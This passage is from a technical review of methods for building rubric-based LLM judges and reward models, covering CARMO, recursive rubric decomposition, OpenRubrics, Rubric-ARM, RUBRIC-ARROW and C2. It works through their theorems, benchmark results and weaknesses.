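The cheapest rubric is a fixed list that the judge applies to every prompt. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, argue against fixed lists with a theorem. Let c₁ to cₙ be a response's scores on n fixed criteria, and let R be its true quality. The judge estimates R by weighting the scores and adding a constant. For any finite set of criteria, there is some true reward R for which

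min E[(R − α₁c₁ − … − αₙcₙ − β)²] = Var(R)

The left side is the smallest average squared error that any choice of weights can achieve. The right side is the error from ignoring the criteria and always guessing the average quality. For this R, a weighted sum of the criteria predicts quality no better than that guess.

In the proof, each criterion is a direction in the space of all possible scoring functions. A finite list of criteria covers only a small part of that space, so some reward is always at right angles to all of them and therefore uncorrelated with them.

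The theorem implies very little about any given domain. It guarantees that the criteria miss some reward, but that reward may be an arbitrary function nobody cares about. For example, half a dozen fixed criteria might capture nearly everything that matters in summaries of school letters.

The theorem also covers only weighted sums. Suppose summaries of 20, 50 and 80 words are equally common and only the 50-word ones are good. Word count then has zero correlation with quality, although it determines quality. Replacing "word count" with "close to 50 words" would fix the problem without a new rubric for each prompt.

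The theorem also doesn't favor prompt-specific criteria. If a writer produces five criteria for every prompt, the score on "the first criterion written for this prompt" is a function of the prompt and the response, and so are the other four scores. The theorem applies to these five functions too, so there is some true reward that they can't capture either. Gupta and colleagues present their theorems as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of fixed criteria in practice.

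Their other theorem states that a judge with n relevant criteria predicts quality better than a judge whose n criteria include some irrelevant ones. The theorem assumes that the generated criteria are all relevant, which is the point in dispute. It also doesn't account for duplication. Ten relevant criteria that all measure the same thing can predict quality less well than five distinct relevant criteria mixed with five irrelevant ones.

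In CARMO, a model writes criteria for the prompt and then scores the responses against them. Compared with a judge using a standard fixed prompt, this raised the average score across RewardBench's four groups by 1.5 to 1.7 points for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and made no difference for GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini gained 5.8 points, nearly all of it from the hard chat group, where its accuracy rose from 65.6 to 85.7 percent. That is higher than the 82.4 percent the full GPT-4o reached with the same method, so the figure needs replication.

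Writing the criteria in a separate first call worked better on almost every part of RewardBench than writing them in the same call as the score. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to consistency, since with separate calls every response to a prompt is scored against the same criteria.

### Recursive rubric decomposition

Prompt-specific criteria can still be too general. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, by researchers at Meta, proposes a method called recursive rubric decomposition (RRD) that keeps splitting criteria until they separate good responses from one another. It works as follows:

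1. The rubric writer reads the prompt and eight sample responses, four by GPT-4o and four by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It writes a first rubric, with 7.4 criteria on average.
2. A model checks every sample against every criterion. If more than two samples meet a criterion, the writer proposes two narrower criteria in its place.
3. One filter discards any criterion that favors a response by a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over one by GPT-4o. Another discards criteria that repeat or contradict existing ones.
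4. The cycle continues until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. By then the rubric has about 20 criteria.
5. The judge marks each criterion yes or no for each response, and a program adds the marks. Criteria that tend to agree with one another get lower weights.

One example is a law question from JudgeBench about whether a court should admit evidence of a student's reputation for dishonesty in a suit for malicious prosecution. The first rubric requires that the response "correctly considers the legal elements" of the claim. The final one lists the four elements the response must identify, including malice and the absence of probable cause.

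The researchers tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, each as both rubric writer and judge, on the 350 JudgeBench pairs and on 10,200 human preferences from PPE. *Chasing the Tail* describes an earlier method that refines rubrics until they distinguish between high-quality responses.

| Criteria | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama | PPE, GPT-4o | PPE, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 57.4 | 67.1 | 66.9 |
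| From the prompt alone | 42.9 | 41.5 | 55.2 | 56.7 |
| From the prompt and samples | 66.8 | 56.0 | 64.7 | 65.9 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 67.6 | 56.9 | 66.4 | 66.3 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 61.1 | 71.2 | 68.2 |
| RRD, weights from a language model | 72.4 | 63.5 | 72.6 | 69.7 |
| RRD, weights from correlations | 73.3 | 64.8 | 73.7 | 70.9 |

Writing criteria from the prompt alone lowered scores sharply. Letting the writer see sample responses recovered most of the loss, but this beat using no rubric in only one of the four comparisons. Full RRD beat using no rubric in all four, by 4.0 to 17.7 points.

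The PPE results are more reliable than the JudgeBench results. JudgeBench scores, based on 350 pairs, have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the order of the three weighting schemes there could be due to chance. The stopping rule of 15 rejections also gave the best JudgeBench score of the four values the researchers tried. On PPE, the standard error is below half a point, and correlation-based weights beat equal weights by 2.5 points for GPT-4o and 2.7 for Llama.

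### Why correlated criteria add so little

The mathematics behind RRD shows why a longer rubric is not always better. For a pair of responses, let Y be +1 if the first is better and −1 if the second is. Each criterion votes +1 or −1. If criterion k is right with probability p, its edge over guessing is μₖ = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect criterion. Its vote is then μₖY plus an error Zₖ that averages zero.

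The judge adds the votes with weights w. If the first response is better, the total is w·μ + w·Z, where w·μ stands for w₁μ₁ + … + wₘμₘ. The verdict is wrong only if the errors pull the total down to zero or below, that is, if w·Z ≤ −w·μ. Write a for w·μ and V for wᵀΣw, the variance of the combined error, where Σ is the table of the errors' variances and covariances. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with the same variance, then for any positive λ

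P(w·Z ≤ −a) ≤ e^(−λa) · E[e^(−λ w·Z)] ≤ exp(λ²V/2 − λa)

The right side is smallest at λ = a/V, which gives

P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−Ξ/2), where Ξ = (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Ξ is a ratio of signal to noise, and a good rubric makes it large. For m equally weighted criteria that share the same edge μ, error variance σ² and correlation ρ, it simplifies to

Ξ = mμ² / (σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ])

Ten criteria that are each right 60 percent of the time each have an edge of 0.2 and an error variance of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. If their errors are independent, Ξ = 10 × 0.04 / 0.96, or about 0.42. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is multiplied by 5.5 and Ξ falls to about 0.08, so the ten criteria carry as much signal as 1.8 independent ones. Adding more criteria with the same accuracy and correlation would hardly help, because Ξ cannot exceed 0.083 however many there are.

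The bound is too loose to predict accuracy. For the ten independent criteria, it allows an error rate of up to 81 percent, while a simple vote among them would be wrong about 27 percent of the time (counting ties as half right). With the correlated criteria, a normal approximation puts the vote's error rate at about 39 percent, barely better than one criterion alone. The ratio is therefore more useful for comparing rubrics than for predicting how often a judge will be wrong.

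The best weights depend on each criterion's edge, which nobody can measure without labels. RRD avoids using labels by "whitening" the scores, which makes them uncorrelated with equal variance, and then weighting the whitened scores equally. The resulting weights on the original scores, w, are proportional to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the original scores and **1** is a vector of ones.

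Whitening does not help with the ten correlated criteria, because they are all equally redundant and so get equal weights anyway. It helps when the redundancy is uneven. Suppose three criteria have the same edge and error variance, two of them have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent. Whitening gives the two correlated criteria a weight of 0.75 each and the third a weight of 1. This raises Ξ by about 6 percent over equal weights, while the best possible weights would raise it by about 8 percent.

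When correlations are estimated without labels, whitening lowers the weights of accurate criteria because it treats their agreement as redundancy. For example, two criteria that are each right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, will give verdicts with a correlation of 0.64 because both usually agree with the truth.

### What the samples and the filter build in

Much of RRD's gain on JudgeBench depends on which models wrote the sample responses. GPT-4o reached 73.3 percent with samples from both itself and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72.4 percent with only Gemini's, and 62.3 percent with only its own. About 11 of the 17.7 points gained disappear without the samples from Gemini, a stronger model whose answers GPT-4o could not otherwise consult.

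JudgeBench tests correctness, so good sample answers help a judge even without criteria. The instructions forbid criteria that answer the question, but some come close to doing so. In the law example, one final criterion requires the response to state that character evidence is admissible when character is directly at issue, which is the substance of one of the ten answer options. The study lacks a fair baseline in which a free-form judge sees the same Gemini answers. Earlier experiments with reference answers suggest that seeing them would improve such a judge a great deal.

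Discarding criteria that score Llama 3 8B's responses above GPT-4o's also assumes that the stronger model is better in every respect. This is reasonable for factual accuracy. But if GPT-4o tends to write too much, a criterion that rewards brevity will favor the weaker model's shorter answer and be discarded. The same can happen to criteria that reward caution, admitting uncertainty, or refusing a dangerous request. A policy trained on the remaining criteria would learn GPT-4o's faults along with its strengths.

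The researchers acknowledge that the filter can fail on such criteria. They describe it as a sanity check and recommend turning it off in those domains, or comparing several strong models instead. They did not report results without the filter, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

Splitting criteria can also go too far. In one PPE example, a user wants the shortest possible email selling website speed improvements to online shops. The first rubric has seven sensible criteria, including a 100-word limit and a ban on technical jargon. The final rubric has thirty criteria and omits both the word limit and the ban on jargon. It requires an analogy, case studies, industry statistics, an outline of the process and the specific technologies involved, so no short email could satisfy it. One criterion requires exact dollar figures for the recipient's losses, which the sender would have to invent.

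In another example, the question is how many apples are left if there are ten today and someone ate one yesterday. The first rubric covered the answer adequately, but decomposition added two criteria that reward imaginative storytelling. The splitting rule leads to this because, when every sample is correct, the rubric writer must look for some other difference between them, however trivial.

### RRD as a training reward

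The researchers also used RRD to train two small policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 4,000 user prompts with a variant of GRPO. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and GPT-OSS-120B scored the responses. In one baseline, GPT-OSS-120B judged the responses without a rubric.

With RRD, the reward rose by about 150 to 160 percent for Qwen and 55 to 60 percent for Llama, compared with 10 to 20 percent for earlier rubric methods. These figures are hard to compare because each method measures progress on its own scale. A rubric with stricter criteria starts from a lower score, so the same improvement appears as a larger percentage increase.

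Separate benchmarks give a fairer picture. BiGGen Bench covers general assistant tasks, and HealthBench-Hard is a difficult part of HealthBench:

| Reward | Qwen, BiGGen | Qwen, HealthBench-Hard | Llama, BiGGen | Llama, HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9 | 55.9 | 67.0 | 37.1 |
| Direct judge | 78.5 | 57.0 | 66.3 | 44.1 |
| Rubric from prompt and samples | 79.2 | 59.3 | 66.9 | 47.2 |
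| *Chasing the Tail* | 78.6 | 58.7 | 67.3 | 47.5 |
| RRD, weights from correlations | 82.8 | 61.7 | 71.1 | 49.3 |

RRD beat the direct judge by 4 to 5 points in every column. The comparison uses the same judging model for both methods, which few studies do, but the direct judge gave preferences while the rubric judge scored responses one at a time. Both benchmarks also grade responses with written criteria, which may favor a policy trained with written criteria.

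The simpler rubrics, with criteria drawn from the prompt and samples, lowered BiGGen's safety score from 75.9 to 71.1 for Qwen and from 70.1 to 61.0 for Llama. With RRD, the score rose to 79.5 for Qwen and 70.9 for Llama. Generated rubrics had also hurt small judges most on safety prompts, so a weakness in judging may well carry over to the policy.

### Criteria from preferred and rejected responses

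RRD relies on a guess about which sample is better, but a preference dataset already records this. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, give a language model a prompt and two responses, labeled preferred and rejected, and ask for criteria that explain the difference. They call this contrastive rubric generation.

The model writes two kinds of criteria. Hard rules are explicit demands in the prompt, such as a word limit. Principles are broader qualities that the comparison brings out, such as sound reasoning or a consistent tone. The same model then judges the pair again using the new rubric, and the researchers keep the rubric only if the verdict matches the label.

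This consistency filter removes rubrics that favor the rejected response, but it is a weak test. The model knows which response was preferred when it writes the rubric, and then applies the rubric to the same pair. If only the preferred response happened to use bullet points, "uses bullet points" would pass the filter.

Liu and colleagues then use the surviving rubrics to train a model that writes rubrics from the prompt alone. This is a safeguard because the model can learn a criterion only if something in the prompt predicts it. They also train a separate judge to apply the rubrics. The two models, each built on Qwen3-8B, form Rubric-RM.

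In one test, the prompt asked for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two free-form judges chose a longer response that broke the limit, and one of them wrongly stated that both responses kept to it. Listing the limit as a hard rule made Rubric-RM check a requirement it could easily have missed, and it chose the response that obeyed the limit.

Across ten benchmark scores, Rubric-RM averaged 70.1 percent. The best 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 averaged 61.7, and the untrained Qwen3-8B, writing and applying its own rubrics, averaged 57.7. Liu and colleagues credit the 12.4-point gain over the untrained model to their contrastive criteria and filtering. But Rubric-RM also learned from many labelled preferences, and no free-form judge in the study trained on them. About half of the scores measure instruction following, where rubrics tend to help even without training.

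For reference, the same results include Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which averaged 64.9 percent when it judged directly and 71.3 percent with rubrics written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. More than 70 percent of that gain comes from two domains of RewardBench 2. In one of them, precise instructions, the direct judge scored 13.2 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so something other than poor judgement probably lowered its score. Without those two domains, the average gain is 2.3 points. With rubrics, accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary chat fell by 10 points.

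Rubric-RM is fairly quick for a judge that generates text before giving its verdict. It took 131 seconds to process 100 samples, while the 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1, which generate longer reasoning, took 171 to 260 seconds.

DPO training on preference labels from Rubric-RM gave modest gains. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, from 77.3 to 79.5. Labels from a general AI judge lowered the score to 75.2, and labels from an earlier checklist method raised it to 78.6. The checklist method did slightly better than Rubric-RM on InfoBench, another instruction-following test (84.1 against 83.0). On HealthBench, a version of Rubric-RM for science raised the policy's score from 21.6 to 23.8, while RM-R1 raised it to 22.7.

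### Learning which criteria decide close cases

OpenRubrics generates a new rubric for each prompt, whereas Support Vector Rubrics, a method from Sun and colleagues, uses a bank of learned criteria shared across prompts. It builds that bank by concentrating on the pairs of responses that are hardest to tell apart.

For criterion i and responses a and b, a judge decides whether each response passes and which one is better. The result zᵢ combines the difference in passes (−1, 0 or +1) with 0.25 for the preferred response. A criterion that both responses pass can therefore still count slightly in favor of one of them. The overall margin is

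F(x, a, b) = Σ αᵢ(x) wᵢ zᵢ

where wᵢ is the criterion's general importance and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to prompt x. A positive margin means that a wins. Training mainly minimizes log(1 + e^(−F)) over pairs in which a is the preferred response. This is the loss for the Bradley–Terry model with F in place of the difference between two scores, so the system resembles a scalar reward model whose inputs are verdicts on readable criteria.

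After each round of training, the system collects the pairs that it still gets wrong or barely gets right. For each pair, a language model writes plausible but inferior responses, and the system keeps the one that comes closest to beating the preferred response. The criteria writer then proposes criteria to separate the new pairs, and the system prunes criteria that are rarely used, unimportant or repetitive. Over three rounds, the number of criteria in active use grew from 19 to 86.

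This method nearly matched expert rubrics on RubricBench. Its performance fell by 9.3 points when the rubric writer was asked what makes a good response instead of what separates two responses. It fell by 5.2 points without the focus on close pairs and by 3.8 without the artificial responses. The wording of the request therefore mattered more than either of the elaborate steps that followed it, though less than the learned weights.

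The bank also worked for judges that weren't used to build it. Four other models, including GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, scored between 77.4 and 82.4 percent with the same criteria and weights. So a team could build one bank and keep using it after changing judges.

The learned criteria matched the expert rubrics in overall accuracy, but in 26.8 percent of pairs the judge was right with one and wrong with the other, with these cases split about evenly between the two. In one case, a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement. The learned criteria favored a neat list of suggestions, while the expert rubric required a revised statement. None of the learned criteria checked whether the response had performed the task.

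The gain is almost zero on ordinary benchmarks. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.2 percent across RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench with the learned criteria, and 87.0 percent when it judged directly. The bank may help mainly with pairs chosen because they mislead judges. Sun and colleagues did not use the bank to train a policy.

RRD scored 57.6 percent on RubricBench with the same judge, only 2.4 points above judging directly and slightly below the score with rubrics that the judge wrote itself. RRD's developers did not run this test, and researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, but the result is a reason to doubt that RRD's gains on JudgeBench carry over to other hard pairs.

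Eval-Skill also learns from labelled cases, but it needs only 100 per domain and writes a guide in place of a weighted bank.

### Criteria from the differences between two responses

The methods described so far fix their criteria before the judge sees the pair of responses. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, instead have the judge write a new rubric for every pair. The judge first lists the important differences between the two responses and turns them into weighted criteria. It then compares the responses on each criterion, giving a score from −2 to 2, and a program computes the weighted average.

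A meta-rubric is a written guideline that tells the judge how to choose criteria and which failures are unacceptable. To improve it, a language model proposes additions, deletions and changes. The judge tries each version on about 2,000 labelled pairs, and the four most accurate versions go on to the next round. The model that proposes the edits receives only each version's accuracy, not the pairs, which makes it harder to write rules for particular cases. For subjective domains, people also study the judge's mistakes and revise the guideline by hand.

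With a Qwen3 model of 235 billion parameters as the judge, the system scored 90.7 percent on RewardBench 2 and 82.3 percent on about 1,200 Chinese conversations from PPE. Jia and colleagues then changed one part at a time:

| Version | RewardBench 2 | PPE, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| No explicit list of differences | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Criteria from the prompt alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
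| Pointwise scoring | 86.1 | 76.2 |
| Original, unimproved guideline | 85.4 | 74.6 |

The comparison and the content of the rubric appear to matter by similar amounts. Switching to pointwise scoring lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.6 points, writing criteria without seeing the responses lowered it by 4.5, and using the original guideline lowered it by 5.3. The comparison mattered less on tests of correctness, where pointwise scoring lowered the score by 1.9 points on RM-Bench and only 0.7 on JudgeBench.

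However, every version uses a rubric. The table has no result for the same model comparing the same pairs with free-form reasoning, so it can't show how much of the 90.7 percent comes from rubrics. A strong free-form judge might already score nearly as high.

The treatment of ties adds more doubt. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as "Same". This happened with 20.1 percent of pairs in the Chinese conversations. That figure and the reported accuracy of 82.3 percent add up to more than 100 percent, so not all ties can have counted as errors. If the accuracy covers only the pairs that the judge decided, the judge picked the right response in about 66 percent of all pairs. The scalar reward models in the comparison cannot return ties on hard pairs in this way. Jia and colleagues also consulted several language-model judges before marking what they considered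 obvious labelling errors in these conversations, which may favor a system built on such a judge.

Writing criteria after reading both responses also brings back the risk that the judge will choose criteria to justify the response it already prefers. Jia and colleagues expect the list of differences to reduce this risk, because it describes the responses before the judge ranks them, but they concede that the judge may already have formed a preference.

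A training test replaced a scalar reward model with the system and kept the policy and data the same. The average score over five benchmarks rose from 68.4 to 71.3, and a pointwise version reached 69.4. Most of the gain came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model grades creative writing and rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The score on EQ-Bench, which tests emotional understanding, fell by one point. Because the baseline was a scalar model, the improvement could have come from using any large judge.

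Generating a rubric for every pair takes a lot of compute during training. To limit the number of comparisons, the system compares each response with one other, drawn at random from the same group. Scoring still took 45 percent of the time in each training step, with 128 GPUs running the judge. The share of comparisons with no winner, marked "Same," rose from about 30 percent at the start to 45 percent by step 70, because responses from a single policy resemble one another far more than the pairs in a benchmark do.

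## How are rubric writers and judges trained from preference data?

Researchers train a rubric writer by trial and error. The writer produces a rubric, a judge uses it to choose between two responses, and the writer receives a reward if the choice matches the preference label. Most methods also train the judge on the same labels. The resulting systems are far more accurate than untrained models that write and apply their own rubrics, but most of the gain comes from training them to imitate example rubrics and judgements before the trial and error begins. In the one study that includes a free-form judge trained on the same preferences, giving that judge a trained writer's rubrics added only about 1.5 points.

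### Giving credit to a rubric

A preference dataset records which of two responses is better, but not which criteria make it better. The only evidence about a rubric is the verdict it leads to, which also depends on the judge. A good rubric can go unrewarded because the judge misapplied it, and a useless one can be rewarded because the judge would have been right without it. Researchers call the difficulty of determining which part was responsible for a shared result a credit assignment problem.

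A verdict reveals little about a rubric's weights. In the school letter example, if the label favors the plain summary, any weight below 8 for the main point gives the right verdict and earns the same reward. To address this problem in rubrics for emotional-support conversations, *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a second reward for ranking the weights in an order that fits the preferred response.

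Liu and Wang simplify the problem by keeping the judge fixed while they train ReVeR's rubric writer. A rubric gets a reward of 1 if it is well formed and leads the judge to score the preferred response strictly higher, and 0 otherwise. They point out that getting a rubric to distinguish two given responses is a different goal from making it faithful to the task, and they measure both.

### Training the writer and the judge in turn

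Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train both parts of Rubric-ARM. They treat the rubric as a hidden action, a step on the way to the verdict that the data never record. If ℓ is the label, the aim is to find a writer G and a judge J that maximize

P(v = ℓ), where R = G(x) and v = J(x, Y, R)

Both models start from Qwen3-8B, and training has four steps:

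1. Both models imitate synthetic rubrics and judgements, following the OpenRubrics recipe.
2. The researchers freeze the writer and train the judge with GRPO. The writer produces one rubric per prompt, which they store and reuse. The judge writes seven judgements of each pair. A judgement earns a reward for picking the labelled response, and another for explaining its assessment of every criterion before the verdict.
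3. They freeze the judge and train the writer, again with GRPO. The writer produces six rubrics per prompt, and the judge gives one verdict under each, without random sampling. A rubric earns 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for three rounds, using a new part of the data each time.

GRPO compares the six rubrics for a prompt with one another. If all six lead to the right verdict, their rewards are equal and the writer learns nothing from that prompt. Training therefore teaches the writer which rubrics work better than others, but it never compares them with using no rubric. This may help explain why *Beyond Rubrics* later found that Rubric-ARM's judge did slightly better on RewardBench 2 without rubrics.

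### The argument for taking turns

Xu and colleagues justify this schedule with an argument about noise in the gradient, which is the direction in which training changes a model's weights. Each update estimates the gradient from a few samples. Let p be the probability that the judge is right under rubric R. Let u_J be the gradient of the log-probability of the judge's correct verdict, and let u_G be the gradient of the log-probability of the writer's rubric.

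With a fixed rubric, the judge's estimate is u_J when the verdict is right and zero when it is wrong, so its variance is

Var(judge) = p|u_J|² − p²|u_J|² = p(1 − p)|u_J|²

The writer's estimate has an extra source of noise, because some rubrics lead to the right verdict more often than others:

Var(writer) = E[p(1 − p)|u_G|²] + Var(p·u_G)

The theorem states that the writer's gradient is noisier than the judge's if

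|u_G| / |u_J| > √[(1 − p) / (1 − p + Cp)]

where C, between 0 and 1, measures how much the writer's gradients vary between rubrics. For p = 0.75 and C = 0.2, the writer's gradient must be at least 79 percent as long as the judge's. Xu and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because both models write texts of similar length. They conclude that the judge should train first, to give the writer a more reliable signal.

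The theorem provides weaker support for alternating training than it appears to. Its result follows almost immediately from squaring and rearranging the assumption. The comparison is also uneven, because the writer's variance includes differences between rubrics, while the judge's variance is calculated with the rubric held fixed. Storing one rubric per prompt makes the judge train repeatedly on whichever rubric the writer happened to produce, so chance still affects the judge's training. The theorem also compares the two phases only with each other, so it doesn't show whether alternating between them is better than training both models at once.

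An experiment by Xu and colleagues gives some direct support for training the judge first. When they trained the writer first in each round, the average over ten benchmark scores fell from 74.8 to 72.4. Most of the drop came from the precise instructions score in RewardBench 2, which covers only 160 prompts and fell from 41.9 to 24.4. The other nine scores fell by an average of 0.8 points. Removing the format reward lowered the average to 72.6, with most of the loss on the same 160 prompts. Neither experiment trained both models at once.

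### What Rubric-ARM achieves

Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 percent, while Rubric-RM, the earlier pair of models from OpenRubrics, which learned by imitation alone, averaged 70.1. The best 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 averaged 74.0, but it has a different base model and training data. None of the ten scores comes from a dedicated test of safety, mathematics or factuality.

In one case, the user describes the suffering that wars cause and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. One free-form judge chose a response about armed conflict, and another produced confused reasoning and no verdict. Rubric-ARM's first criterion required the response to address thumb wars directly, and its judge chose the response that did.

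Rubric-ARM is also less sensitive to the order of the responses. Across six benchmarks, its accuracy varied with the order by an average of 1.3 points, compared with 2.5 for Rubric-RM, 4.6 and 6.2 for two versions of RM-R1, and 22.1 for a 7-billion-parameter RRM. Xu and colleagues credit the random shuffling of responses during the judge's training. A free-form judge could be trained the same way, so the result is not clear evidence that rubrics make a judge more stable.

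The researchers tested Rubric-ARM as a source of rewards by using it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DPO with Rubric-ARM's labels raised the model's average score on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, two tests of open-ended answers, from 41.0 to 51.7. Labels from Rubric-RM raised it to 48.6, and labels from Skywork, a scalar reward model, to 47.9. In GRPO, the judge compared each response with a reference answer from the same policy, in both orders. The policy's average over instruction-following and chat tests rose from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when RM-R1 was the judge. RM-R1 also writes its own rubrics for chat requests, so the GRPO comparison is between two judges that write rubrics first.

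### Soft scores in place of yes or no

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, adapt the alternating method to a pointwise judge. Yes-or-no marks are a problem for such a judge because two different responses can easily meet the same criteria and tie. RUBRIC-ARROW instead scores each criterion by the judge's confidence:

dₖ = P(true) − P(false)

A criterion that the judge gives a 90 percent probability of being met scores 0.8, and one at 60 percent scores 0.2, although a yes-or-no judgment would count both as met. The response's score is the weighted average of these values.

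The judge scores each response several times under a fixed writer. A judgement of the preferred response earns 1 if its score is above the other response's average, and a judgement of the other response earns 1 if its score is below the preferred one's average. Comparing with an average makes the reward less noisy. If the scores have normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ and the true gap between the responses is Δ, the probability that a comparison puts them in the right order is

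Φ(Δ / (σ√(1 + 1/n)))

where n is the number of scores in the average and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the gap equals the noise, this probability is 76 percent for n = 1 and 83 percent for n = 8.

In the writer's phase, a rubric's reward is 1 if the frozen judge scores the preferred response higher, minus a penalty for length and repetition. Without the penalty, average accuracy fell from 73.1 to 72.3 percent.

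Jiang and colleagues also tested how soft scores resolve ties, with clear benefits on only one of two benchmarks:

| Verdict with yes-or-no marks | InfoBench, right with soft scores | IFBench, right with soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | 98 of 140 | 68 of 115 |
| Right | 305 of 312 | 234 of 255 |
| Wrong | 5 of 36 | 13 of 74 |

On InfoBench, soft scores gave the right verdict on 408 of 488 pairs. Keeping the yes-or-no verdicts and breaking ties at random would get about 382 right. On IFBench, soft scores got 315 of 444 right, only two or three more than random tie-breaking would. The researchers' control was easy to beat because it replaced every score with a random one, even for pairs that were not tied, which made about half of the correct verdicts wrong.

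The RUBRIC-ARROW paper presents its method as a way to avoid relying on frontier models, but only the reinforcement learning stage avoids them. In the earlier imitation stage, both models learn from OpenRubrics' synthetic rubrics and from judgements by GPT-5-mini. The imitation stage accounts for most of the improvement. The next table gives each kind of judge's average over the same ten benchmark scores. All the judges are built on Qwen3-8B, and the pairwise result after imitation is Rubric-RM's.

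| Judge | Untrained, own rubrics | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise (Rubric-ARM) | 58.9 | 70.1 | 74.8 |
| Pointwise (RUBRIC-ARROW) | 57.3 | 69.3 | 73.1 |

Imitation accounted for about 70 percent of the total gain for the pairwise judge and 76 percent for the pointwise one. *CDRRM* (2026) uses only imitation, training both its rubric writer and its judge on a teacher model's output.

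The pattern is similar for the policy. GRPO training with RUBRIC-ARROW as the reward model raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on IFEval and AlpacaEval from 56.1 to 65.4. The version of RUBRIC-ARROW trained only by imitation raised it to 63.6, so reinforcement learning on preferences added 1.8 points of the 9.3-point gain. RM-R1 raised the average to 63.2 and Skywork to 63.0.

### A judge that can reject a rubric

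Both of these methods train the judge to follow whatever rubric it receives. Kawabata and Sugawara had found that poor rubrics mislead judges, so they designed C2 to let the judge ignore poor rubrics. C2's rubric writer reads the prompt and both responses. The method needs no rubrics from people or other models. It trains on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose preference labels come from an AI model's ratings.

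To find good and bad rubrics, the researchers measure how each one changes an untrained model's verdict. The model's margin is

m = log P(labelled response) − log P(other response)

A positive margin means the verdict is correct. The model writes 16 rubrics for each pair. A rubric is helpful if its margin is above both 0 and m₀, the margin without a rubric, and misleading if its margin is below both. For example, if m₀ is 0.4, a rubric with a margin of 0.9 is helpful, one with −0.5 is misleading, and one with 0.2 is neither. Unlike Rubric-ARM's reward, this test credits a rubric only for improving on what the model would have done alone.

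For each pair, the researchers keep the most helpful and most misleading of 16 rubrics written by the model itself. With Tulu 3 8B, 4,903 of the 5,000 pairs (98 percent) had at least one rubric that led the model to the right answer and another that led it to the wrong one. With Qwen3-8B, 4,648 pairs (93 percent) did. Most single rubrics barely changed the model's confidence, but the most extreme of the 16 could reverse nearly any verdict.

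The rubric writer learns from these pairs of rubrics through DPO. The judge trains with GRPO on examples with a helpful rubric, a misleading rubric or no rubric. When there is a rubric, the judge must first label it helpful or misleading, and it receives separate rewards for that label, the right verdict and correct formatting. After training, if the judge labels a rubric misleading, it judges the pair of responses again without one.

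On four benchmarks, C2 averaged 58.3 percent with Tulu and 78.5 with Qwen, compared with 55.0 and 74.7 for a free-form judge trained on the same 5,000 pairs. C2 still led by about 2 to 3 points on RewardBench when the free-form judge used an equal number of tokens to vote over repeated judgements, so more computation does not explain the difference.

The ablations make it possible to separate the writer's contribution from the judge's. These are averages over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2:

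| Judge | Rubrics | Tulu 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | None | 61.4 | 79.6 |
| Free-form | From untrained writer | 58.6 | 80.5 |
| Free-form | From trained writer | 62.7 | 81.2 |
| C2 | From untrained writer | 63.3 | 82.0 |
| C2 | From trained writer | 64.5 | 83.5 |

With the trained writer's rubrics, the free-form judge scored 1.3 points higher for Tulu and 1.6 higher for Qwen than it did with no rubric. These gains are not much larger than the variation between training runs, which was typically 0.3 to 1.3 points on single benchmarks. Replacing the free-form judge with C2's judge added another 1.8 points for Tulu and 2.3 for Qwen.

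Without misleading rubrics in training, the judge's average fell to 60.9 for Tulu, slightly below the free-form judge with no rubric, and to 80.7 for Qwen. The ability to reject rubrics made the judge more robust to poor ones. When the share of poor rubrics rose from 10 to 90 percent on a set of hard pairs, the Qwen free-form judge's accuracy fell from 73 to 52 percent, while C2's fell from 76 to 70. The weaker Tulu judge sometimes rejected good rubrics, and it did slightly worse than the free-form judge when 90 percent of the rubrics were good.

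Kawabata and Sugawara also had each judge rank responses to 20,000 prompts, then trained policies on the rankings with DPO. The Tulu policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, corrected for length, rose from 12.8 percent to 19.0 with the free-form judge and 25.0 with C2. The Qwen policy's rose from 37.4 percent to 38.2 and 40.9, respectively. Both judges use the same base models and preference data, so this comparison is better evidence for rubrics than a comparison with a scalar model.

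### One model as policy and rubric writer

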